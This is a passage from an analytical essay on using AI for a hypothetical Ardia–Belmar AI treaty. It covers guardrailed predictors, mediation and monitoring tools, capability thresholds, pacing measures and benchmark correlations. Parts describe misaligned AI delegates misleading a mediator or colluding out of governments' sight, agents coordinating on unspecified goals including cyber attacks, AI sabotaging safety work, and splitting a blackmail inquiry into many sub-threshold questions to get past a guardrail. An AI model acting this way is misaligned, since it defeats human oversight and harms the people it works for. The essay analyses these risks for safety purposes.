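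LawZero treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). It aims to increase intelligence and limit the other two. A Scientist AI would therefore model humans in detail and could predict how Belmar might deceive inspectors. LawZero claims that the system would have no reason to deceive anyone itself.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives the mathematical argument for that claim. It relies on two main choices about training. First, developers would convert ordinary text into records of who claimed what. "Belmar's minister said that the site is closed" would enter the data as a fact, while "the site is closed" would remain a hypothesis for the predictor to assess. Second, developers would never reward the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer.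 LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of such rewards with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game to be right.

A separate program, the guardrail, uses the predictor to compare the chance of a specified harm with and without releasing an answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

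The main theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount despite the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors into bands by how far they fall short of the training target. If R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

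Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together. In their example, harming 100 users of a mental-health chatbot takes 100 misjudged exchanges with each, or 10,000 in all. If each misjudgement had a 1% chance and they were independent, the probability would be 10^−20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, and errors with a common cause could be far more likely to occur together. Nobody can directly compute R or C in practice. Experiments could show that a proposed value of R is too low, but they could not certify it on their own. Bengio and colleagues also list what the conversion of text must achieve, but they don't provide a finished algorithm for it. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short in practice and in theory, and that a successful version would have the same alignment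 failures as agentic AI.

Strategic forecasting suits the design best of the four tasks, because a government wants a probability anyway. But publishing even an honest forecast can change events. Suppose a published forecast of 80% that Belmar will cheat would make Ardia so hostile that the chance really became 80%, while a forecast of 10% would keep both sides calm and also prove accurate. Since both forecasts would be accurate, accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice to software outside the predictor, with explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a preference for the forecast less likely to lead to harm. That is sensible, but it means a forecasting system would be steering relations between two states.

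The predictor separates claims from facts, as inspectors need to do when monitoring, but people or other software would have to collect the evidence. In a negotiation, it could serve as the acceptance estimator while others proposed packages and did the talking. It fits risk communication least well. It could check every claim in a leaflet, but it could also estimate how many voters each draft would win over, and a campaign that always printed the highest-scoring draft would be using an honest predictor to maximize persuasion.

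### Forethought's coordination tools

Drexler and Bengio describe systems that may take years to build. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* starts from products that people could begin to build now. It describes six technologies, ordered roughly by how achievable they are today, and four of them bear directly on the treaty.

In fast facilitation, an AI system interviews 3 to 300 people privately, maps where they agree, and revises a proposal until they can live with it. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from 2024, already does a version of this. In automated negotiation, each side has an AI delegate that learns its preferences, and a neutral mediator hears confidential information from both and searches for a deal. In automated arbitration, the parties agree in advance to send disputes to an AI adjudicator, which gathers evidence, weighs the arguments and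 explains its decision, with the option of appealing to people. In confidential monitoring, two organisations hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions. The auditor examines all the relevant data of one organisation and reports its conclusions and any sign of tampering to both. The operator then deletes the data.

Forethought's estimates of what each tool can do and what it lacks are as follows.

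| Tool | Within reach of present models | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | Collecting and condensing many people's views | Accurate maps of a live debate, protection against participants who lie or try to hijack the system |
| Negotiation | Experiments and low-stakes deals, perhaps soon an improvement on ordinary human bargaining | Security for high stakes, delegates that serve a client's real interests and do not flatter |
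| Arbitration | Basic versions of reading contracts, gathering evidence and giving reasons | Judgement for high stakes, a way to handle conflicting evidence about real events, provable neutrality, legal recognition |
| Confidential monitoring | Prototypes, possibly early use in legal, financial and supply-chain audits | Very high reliability, hardware that both sides can trust not to leak |

Of the six, Forethought puts confidential monitoring last and facilitation first. This order is a problem for anyone who hopes to start with the safest tools, because monitoring needs the least understanding of people and facilitation needs a lot. But the main things monitoring lacks are security and reliability, and better strategic ability would not provide them.

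A researcher interviewed for *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, from the British research agency ARIA, is more confident about negotiation. The researcher calls agentic negotiation "surprisingly feasible" and describes agents that negotiate, implement and enforce agreements from end to end. Such agents would be useful, but they would do far more than a service that only returns a list of packages.

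Better security would not stop the parties from lying to the mediator. Suppose Belmar would accept at most 20 surprise inspections a year and Ardia needs at least 12, so a mediator that splits the difference proposes 16. If Belmar claims that its limit is 14, the proposal falls to 13. If Ardia expects this and claims to need 17, the mediator finds no overlap and the treaty fails, although both would have accepted 16. Forethought acknowledges that, under impossibility theorems, no mediator can fully remove the incentive to lie without giving up many good deals. It hopes to design mediators that make lying seldom worthwhile.

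### Cartels, coups and the defence-favoured reply

Forethought concedes that people can coordinate for bad ends too. Companies could use these tools to fix prices, criminals to run rings, and small groups to plot coups. Automated deals might also weaken the social pressure that now rewards decent behaviour, because people would rely less on reputation and goodwill. In its earlier article, Forethought also warned that people could use binding commitments for extortion.

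Forethought gives three replies to the worry that coordination tools could help cartels and plotters. The tools also help the rest of society resist such groups. Somebody will build them anyway, probably with less care. And builders can choose versions that favour defence, such as facilitation that everyone can see, or widely available software that finds loopholes in constitutions and charters. Forethought says it does not yet know which designs are best, and it calls the overall balance an open question.

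Openness provides most of the protection in those examples, because a cartel gains little from a facilitator whose records anyone can read. But Ardia and Belmar need secrecy. A mediator that can hide Belmar's bargaining limits from Ardia can also hide a price-fixing deal from a regulator. An auditor that could assure Ardia that Belmar has no secret chips, while revealing nothing else, could also assure five coup plotters that none of them has talked to the police. The reply is therefore weakest for the confidential tools, which the treaty needs most.

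The Cooperative AI Foundation's course unit *Back-fire Risks* explains that there is no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion, so a filter would struggle to sort good agreements from bad ones by their form. Operators could instead restrict confidential tools to registered users, such as governments negotiating a treaty. That would shut out most criminals, but not a government that uses the tools against its own citizens.

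### Misaligned systems at the table

Forethought's replies concern people who misuse the tools, but some readers had a different worry: AI systems that bargain for people, judge their disputes and store profiles of what they want would give a single misaligned or hacked model a great deal of influence. The reply was that many of the tools could run on models not much stronger than today's, while effective scheming, in which a system hides its own aims, would require considerably more capable models. Operators could also run older, cheaper models alongside newer ones and investigate cases where their outputs differ.

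Running models in parallel helps if they fail in different ways. Suppose an older model misses one slanted clause in ten. If two such models made independent errors, both would miss the same clause only one time in a hundred. If they descend from the same model, they may miss the same clauses, and the rate at which both fail could stay close to one in ten. Another reader made a similar point about negotiation tools, which would share the blind spots and favouritism of the model family they were built on.

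Even a perfectly trustworthy old mediator would not limit who uses it. The tools matter most while AI is advancing quickly, when the delegates may be much stronger than the mediator. A misaligned delegate for Belmar could mislead the mediator without corrupting it, or use the confidential channel to reach an understanding with Ardia's delegate that neither government sees. The defence-favoured reply does not answer this objection. Using weak models throughout would answer it, as long as the tools remain useful at that level and both governments resist the temptation to send a stronger delegate.

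### Removing an ability or spreading it

Drexler is probably right that a system of services need not behave like one agent, since each part can have a limited goal and the whole need not have any. He also argues that collusion among AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. But in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes incidents from 2026 in which agents coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified, including cyber attacks. Services that return one answer and stop have much less opportunity to do this, so the incidents are stronger evidence against dividing work among agents than against dividing it among tools.

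People can reassemble the ability even if the services never collude. Suppose Ardia alone controls the package generator and the acceptance estimator from the treaty example. It could ask for the package that is best for Ardia among those that Belmar would accept with 90% probability. This change to the selection rule turns harmless parts into a system that finds the largest demand Belmar is likely to accept. Drexler concedes that AI services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build.

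The same thing can happen with a single predictor over many questions. The guardrail in the Scientist AI design checks answers one at a time. Suppose Belmar's intelligence service asks 300 questions about an Ardian delegate's debts, habits and friends, and each answer raises the log-odds of successful blackmail by 0.02, which is under the limit for one answer. If the increases add up, they total 6 and multiply the odds by about 400, so a risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 4%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that acceptable answers could combine in this way, and suggest a risk budget for a series of answers. Their theorem does not cover deliberate misuse by people, agents built on top of the predictor, or several predictors that interact. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a current research direction.

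The case for narrow tools succeeds only if the dangerous ability is missing from each part and from every combination of parts that someone could put together. Much of the inspection work passes this test, because services that compare chip sales, power bills and computing logs contain nothing that could be combined into a detailed model of anyone's mind. The negotiation work does not pass, because some part must predict what Belmar's cabinet will accept. Ardia and Belmar could still make the system safer by holding its parts separately. Belmar could keep the predictor of its own cabinet's decisions and answer only a fixed number of questions, about packages that both sides had already proposed. This would prevent Ardia from searching for Belmar's breaking point, but only while Belmar kept control of the predictor and Ardia could not build its own.

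## The case that AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous

Ardia and Belmar would have less reason to keep their negotiation system in separate pieces if a complete system could help them while still being too weak to threaten anyone. People who expect AI to go through such a stage accept that good mediators and good manipulators use the same abilities. But they reject the objection's second premise because they think helping with a treaty takes much less of those abilities than overpowering humanity does.

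Carlsmith uses "AI for AI safety" to mean any strategy that relies heavily on future AI labour to deal with the alignment problem, without requiring people to make radical progress on it themselves first. He wants AI to improve people's ability to build more capable systems safely, estimate how risky a development is, and hold back when safety requires it. Strategic forecasting mostly helps with estimating risk, while negotiation support, monitoring and risk communication help with holding back. He thinks the most important use of AI is alignment research, so the four governance tasks are a smaller part of his argument.

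### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build their own successors. In the safety loop, people use AI that they can already use safely to improve safety research, risk estimates and restraint. These improvements let them safely use more capable AI, which gives them better help. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace the capabilities loop or hold it back.

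In the essay before *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith compares AI development to an expedition through a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. Safety research is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. The treaty between Ardia and Belmar would let two expeditions that distrust each other stand still at the same time.

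Carlsmith notes that a treaty freezing AI at its present level would hurt the safety loop, because the AI helpers would stop improving too.

### The sweet spot

The sweet spot is a range of capability in which AI systems could radically improve safety research, risk evaluation or restraint, if people manage to get this help from them. In this range, the systems also have no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures people have taken.

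The second condition is about what the systems could do, whatever their aims. An AI mediator with bad aims could still be in the sweet spot, so Ardia and Belmar would not have to prove that its aims are good. Carlsmith calls the range beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people depend on them choosing not to.

However, the condition rules out only the worst outcome. Belmar's intelligence service could still misuse a system in the sweet spot, so the governments would have to control who uses it.

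Carlsmith suggests, without arguing for it, that each use of AI may have its own sweet spot, and that AI may be able to help with coordination at a lower level of capability than alignment research requires. This is plausible for inspection records, where the difficulty is mostly the volume of material. It is much less obvious for a mediator that has to find terms two hostile cabinets have missed.

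The idea also affects when to slow down. If governments can hold AI back for only a limited time, Carlsmith sees a case for using that time inside the sweet spot, when AI can contribute most to safety. But he also sees reasons to start earlier, since this could give governments practice and build the institutions they'll need later. He thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races towards dangerous AI and promises to stop at the last second.

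### How small improvements add up

Carlsmith argues that the necessary improvements could come from a very large number of undramatic actions by many people and AI systems, rather than from a single pivotal act. He calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts" and credits the point to Paul Christiano.

For example, suppose the treaty has to pass four stages: the delegations agree on terms, both parliaments ratify them, inspectors catch any serious cheating, and both countries stay in after their first dispute. To use invented numbers, if each stage has a 60% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the treaty has a 13% chance overall. If modest AI help raises each chance to 75%, the overall chance more than doubles, to 32%, because the gains multiply across the stages.

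The result is very different if one stage is almost hopeless. If Belmar's leaders want to race, the chance of agreeing on terms might be 5% whatever the AI does. Improving the other three stages from 60% to 75% then raises the overall chance only from 1.1% to 2.1%. Carlsmith acknowledges that AI labour on its own may not help much if the main obstacle to a pause is political will.

### A model of the time available

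The position becomes clearer with a simple model, which adapts Carlsmith's practice of placing AI capability on a single scale. Suppose AI becomes useful for task *i* at level u_i and dangerous at level D. Here, "dangerous" means able to disempower humanity despite the countermeasures. If capability rises by g points a month, the time available for the task is:

T_i = (D − u_i) / g

Carlsmith's examples of countermeasures, which raise D, include better cybersecurity, monitoring for rogue AI, tools that detect manipulation, and faster vaccine development. A treaty that slows AI development lowers g.

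The numbers in the table are invented. D is 100 and g is 2 points a month. AI becomes useful at 70 for an easy task, comparing chip sales with power bills, and at 96 for a hard one, mediating a dispute that experienced diplomats cannot settle.

| | Comparing records (u = 70) | Mediating (u = 96) |
|---|---|---|
| D = 100, g = 2 | 15 months | 2 months |
| Countermeasures raise D to 108 | 19 months | 6 months |
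| A treaty halves g to 1 | 30 months | 4 months |
| Both | 38 months | 12 months |

The countermeasures add four months to both tasks, but this triples the time available for mediation. They could also create a period of safe use where there was none. If a mediator became useful only at 104, it would become dangerous first, but raising D to 108 would give the two countries two months to use it safely.

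Two months may still be too short to be useful. If Ardia and Belmar need nine months to test the mediator, agree on who runs it and finish their talks, they have enough time only with both countermeasures and slower progress. In every case, they have enough time to use the record-comparison tool. If that tool helps them verify a first, limited slowdown, it lowers g and gives them more time to use the mediator.

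The model assumes steady progress, which is probably too generous. *AI breakout time*, a proposal for an enforceable pause, argues that the last fifth of the way to dangerous capabilities will go faster than the fifth before it, because each new model speeds up work on its successor. If g doubled from 2 to 4 once AI reached 80, the time for comparing records would fall from 15 months to 10, and for mediating from two months to one.

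Capability is also not really a single quantity, as Carlsmith acknowledges. He thinks the idea extends to many abilities at once, with the aim of avoiding unsafe combinations. A commenter on his essay objected that each developer has its own frontier and its own level of safe development, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. For Ardia and Belmar, this means the safe period ends when any developer first builds a dangerous system, even if their own mediator is old and weak.

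### Nobody knows where the danger starts

The model treats D as a known number, but governments would have to estimate it. Suppose the experts' best estimate is 100, with a standard deviation of 6 points. When the mediator becomes useful, at 96, there is about a 25% chance that AI has passed the dangerous level. If the two governments will accept at most a 5% chance, they have to stop at about 90. They would have 10 months to use the record-comparison tool and would never get the mediator.

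Present methods for estimating the risk are poor. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that there is no mature science of risk assessment, and that nobody knows even in theory how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Because companies are under pressure to continue, Westover expects auditors would end up approving dangerous models. Even if people knew where the danger began, planning to stop just before it would be risky, because they may be less able to stop than they think.

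Westover also points out that other parties find it hard to believe a company's promise to stop later, and that a pause at an unpredictable moment may come too late for international coordination. This is a serious problem for the plan to wait for a better mediator, because waiting uses up time the treaty needs. Westover acknowledges one reason to continue, which is that people might secure AI systems better if they paused only once AI could help with security.

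### Useful abilities that people cannot use

An AI system may be able to help before people can get it to do so. Carlsmith worries that people will be unable to tell good work from bad, and that a system seeking power might deliberately do worse at safety work than at other work. Work on a treaty limiting AI would be an obvious target for such sabotage.

The four tasks differ a good deal in how easily people can check the results. Carlsmith notes that forecasting gives concrete numerical feedback, which developers can use to train and test a system. Ardia's officials can check whether a program has matched a chip sale to the right data centre. But they cannot rerun the negotiations with a different mediator to find out whether the first one missed a better deal.

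Abilities that are hard to check may also develop later. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models AI research as a mixture of two kinds of judgement. The first is predicting whether the gains in a small experiment will carry over to a large one, which researchers can test. The second is judging whether the measured gains matter in real use, which is much harder to supervise. The model assumes that each year of progress at the 2025 pace improves the first kind by 3 standard deviations and the second by 0.5.

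If mediation depends mostly on judgement that is hard to supervise, AI could become very good at speeding up AI research while its skill as a mediator lagged. In the invented example, if people could get useful mediation only from a system 4 points more capable than one that could in principle provide it, the two-month period for mediation would disappear. The same gap would leave 13 months for comparing records.

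### What a six-week delay buys

Forecasters have recently become much more pessimistic about how much time is left. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

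Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and the quality of its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

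Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every 17 days of delay. The estimate comes from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that simulates how AI speeds up research on later AI systems. In November, the group fitted the model to METR's evidence by keeping only the simulated trajectories that matched the estimated acceleration. Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is a slight underestimate.

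The gain is so small because Anthropic's research and development continues during the delay. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough to be turned into a superhuman AI researcher through post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour and skills. They also warn that developers could accumulate better algorithms during a slowdown and catch up quickly afterwards. Amodei and Lifland can therefore both be right, since a six-week delay may remove much of a company's lead but give the world very little extra time.

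Other measures could gain more time. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to simulate such waits and found that the effect is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean proposed capping the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

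| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 126 days |
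| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 (Larsen and Dean) | The intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI | About a year |

These estimates all come from the same group's modelling, and the dates behind them depend heavily on its assumptions. When ronbodkin assumed that hard-to-supervise judgement improves as fast as easy-to-supervise judgement, the projected date for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything was June 2027. Assuming slower improvement moved it to February 2029. That 20-month difference is far larger than the time most of the measures in the table would add.

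Larsen and Dean's cap would gain the most time, but it needs independent auditors to verify how companies use their computers, a monitoring task that AI could help with. Larsen and Dean think even a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use that time to set up something more durable.

Even a strong treaty might only slow progress for a while. Carlsmith (2026) warns in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that governments can monitor computing power much more easily than improvements in algorithms, so any computing power that escapes a treaty becomes more useful over time. Suppose Belmar hides enough chips for a training run of 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the treaty's limit. If better algorithms make each operation three times as effective every year, then in about 25 months a run of that size would match a run at the limit today.

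### The view that people must go first

Some researchers reject the whole approach because they think AI labour will be unsafe, unhelpful or both until people have made radical progress on alignment by themselves. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues (2024), who say that plans to align AI step by step with the help of AI have an "ordering error", because people need alignment before they can use the helpers safely. He understands MIRI's leaders to hold a stronger view, that even human researchers are not currently intelligent enough to solve alignment. They would pause AI development worldwide, enhance human intelligence (perhaps by emulating human brains on computers), and have the enhanced people solve alignment.

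In the model's terms, these researchers think that D is below u_i for every task that matters, and that only human work can change this. Carlsmith considers their objections serious, but he thinks it would be foolish to give up now on what may be the most powerful tool available, even though it is also the most dangerous. He points out that AI already helps alignment researchers evaluate the outputs of other models, label the parts of neural networks and look for cheating in a model's written reasoning. These uses are good evidence against the claim that AI labour is useless without a breakthrough, but much weaker evidence that AI can provide the radical improvements that the sweet spot requires.

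Carlsmith also worries that developers could use talk of using AI for safety as an excuse to continue dangerous work. Under the threshold model, that excuse fails for tasks present systems can already do, because building more capable AI can be necessary only for tasks they cannot do. If AI can already compare chip records well enough, Ardia and Belmar could stop development today and still use it to check that both had stopped.

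The dispute about what to do now is therefore largely about the harder tasks and whether governments could agree to stop without AI help on them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow down but thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He doubts that companies are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. Christiano, who originated the argument from many small improvements, has also called for a pause. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

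## Do AI abilities come as a bundle?

The calculations of how long Ardia and Belmar could safely use a mediator put all of an AI system's abilities on one scale. The objection's third premise, that a good enough mediator would also be good at hacking and the rest, rests on a similar assumption. Some researchers have tested this by measuring how closely different abilities rise together from model to model, and others by trying to remove one ability and seeing what happens to the remaining ones.

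### One score from many benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. Each one is useful for only a while, because the best models soon score close to 100%, and few models ever take all of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to combine them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

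score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b controls how sharply scores rise as capability grows. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues found the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

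To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. For a hypothetical harder benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and an α of 2, it predicts 6% and 33%. The published index is rescaled so that GPT-5 has 150 points. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that combining so many benchmarks makes the index harder to interpret, because a number such as 150 does not correspond to anything outside the tests.

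The formula describes each model with a single number and ignores what a benchmark is about. On average, it accounts for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. It would predict scores badly if skill at maths had nothing to do with skill at coding. Ho and colleagues say, however, that no single number can fully describe a model's abilities.

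Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined nearly the same data with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This first component captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark counted positively towards it. A second, much weaker component combined skill at operating computers with weakness at vision and advanced maths. The highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* found the same lopsided profile in May 2026, although for the two newest models the gap between maths and the general index had shrunk to a point or less.

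One factor therefore explains roughly half the variation, and specialisation and noise account for the rest. Researchers disagree about whether there is only one factor. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found one.

### Predicting what people will do

These benchmarks cover little of what a mediator does. Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested something much closer to a human model. They had language models predict how people in 17 countries and regions answered the World Values Survey, what participants chose in psychology experiments, and how Americans in a long-running study answered questions in 2019, given their answers in earlier rounds.

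The researchers began with 85 small models of the same design and varied their training computation from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. Computation alone explained 85% of the differences in error on the survey, 88% on the long-running study and 97% on the experiments. The models learned to understand people from ordinary web text, without being trained specifically to do so.

Ziems and colleagues then compared 35 larger models from seven families on the same jobs and on general benchmarks. They summarised the benchmarks in one general factor, which captured 62% of the variation. Skill at forecasting the long-running study tracked this factor fairly closely, with an r² of 0.60 (the squared correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But it was nearly unrelated to programming skill, with a correlation of 0.10, and to multi-step reasoning, with a correlation of 0.04. The weak link to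 programming is encouraging for anyone who wants a model that can forecast but cannot hack.

However, the 0.60 and the single-benchmark correlations cannot describe the same set of scores. The strongest correlation between these forecasts and any single benchmark was 0.43. If the general factor explains 62% of the variation in the benchmarks, its correlation with the forecasts can be at most 0.43/√0.62, or about 0.55, which gives an r² of at most 0.30. The mismatch may have arisen because some models lacked results on some benchmarks. The figures for the other two jobs are consistent in this respect, but the link between forecasting and general capability may be weaker than reported.

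General capability predicted survey answers much better for some countries than for others. The r² was 0.60 for Canada and 0.06 for Pakistan, and regions whose cities appear more often in web text had higher values. If Belmar is a small country that English-language websites rarely mention, a general model may become very good at judging Ardia's voters while improving much more slowly with Belmar's, which would be a serious flaw in a neutral mediator.

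About a third of the psychology experiments, including some on risk aversion, were also unlikely to become more predictable through scaling alone. Ziems and colleagues picked the five that responded worst to scaling and trained models of up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) directly on the data from those experiments. Larger models did clearly better than smaller ones on only one of the five.

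Progress on the long-running study would be slow too. The best model chose the right answer 65% of the time, and Ziems and colleagues estimate that another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computing power. They tested only models that had not been post-trained, so a small model trained specifically to forecast might do better than its size suggests. Predicting how often an American will go to church is also very different from predicting whether Belmar's cabinet will cheat.

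### Rising together without needing each other

The general factor does not imply that a better mediator has to be a better hacker, though Ardia's advisers might conclude that it does. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company has released twelve models in three generations, trained on separate material for mediation and for hacking. Each generation gets more of both because the company has more computing power. Within a generation, some models happen to get a little extra of one or the other. Each generation contains four models, one for each combination of the scores in its row.

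| Generation | Mediation score | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15 or 25 | 15 or 25 |
| Second | 45 or 55 | 45 or 55 |
| Third | 75 or 85 | 75 or 85 |

The correlation between mediation and hacking skill is 0.96 across all twelve models but zero within any one generation, because it comes entirely from computing power. Neither skill uses the other, so if the company deleted the hacking material before training the third generation, the mediation scores would stay exactly the same.

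Real data have the same weakness. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. But Epoch AI warns that general capability is closely related to training compute and release date, so benchmarks that cover a long period will correlate more strongly. One benchmark includes models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

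Epoch AI's article on Claudiness describes two worlds that could have produced these results, and benchmark scores would look much the same in both. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve performance on all of them at once. In a "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and developers pay to improve each one because their customers want them all.

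The history of AI offers examples of each. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next word, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic focused on coding and its models did not also become exceptional at maths. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. The small models of Ziems and colleagues look more like the deep world, because they learned to predict people without any targeted training. But web text is full of information about people, so a shared data source could explain that result.

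Researchers have to remove one ability from a model to find out whether another depends on it. Benchmark data from ordinary models can't show this, however much there is, because those models improve at everything at once.

### Removing one ability

The most direct method is to delete all text about a subject before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. Their strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier that judged whether they were dangerous. The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

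The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats, the filtering held up more than ten times better than safeguards added after training.

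Rathi and Radford (2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, which is closely related. Their largest filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. When they replaced the medical tokens with blanks, the models predicted medical text only as well as unfiltered models trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents filtered out, the models matched unfiltered models trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

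The effect of scale matters most for the objection. If general capability brought every other ability with it, larger models should have made up for the missing medical text. Instead, Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, across models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. These models are tiny by present standards, and nobody knows whether a frontier model could work out medicine from biology and chemistry with enough reasoning.

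Removing an ability after training works much worse. Unlearning methods adjust a trained model to remove specific knowledge, but Rathi and Radford report that a few steps of further training on the subject usually restore it. Unlearning can also damage other abilities. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compared several methods on models that handle both images and text. The methods that changed the models' parameters weakened general reasoning in every test. Another method, which scrambled the models' internal activity while they reasoned, often left them repeating "wait" pointlessly.

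The fullest test on a frontier model comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training across hundreds of domains, and reports gains in all of them. Hacking was among them, because the general training material included security content and exercises. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, so it removed this material while keeping ordinary coding tasks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the test Moonshot used to measure the effect. The model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing.

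A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of these tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The earlier K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts did a bit more than the raw scores suggest, because scores near 100% have little room to rise. The released model failed twice as often as the uncut one, and on the S-shaped scale of Ho and colleagues, the cuts cancelled about 27% of the improvement since K3. The released model also stayed very strong at ordinary work, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%.

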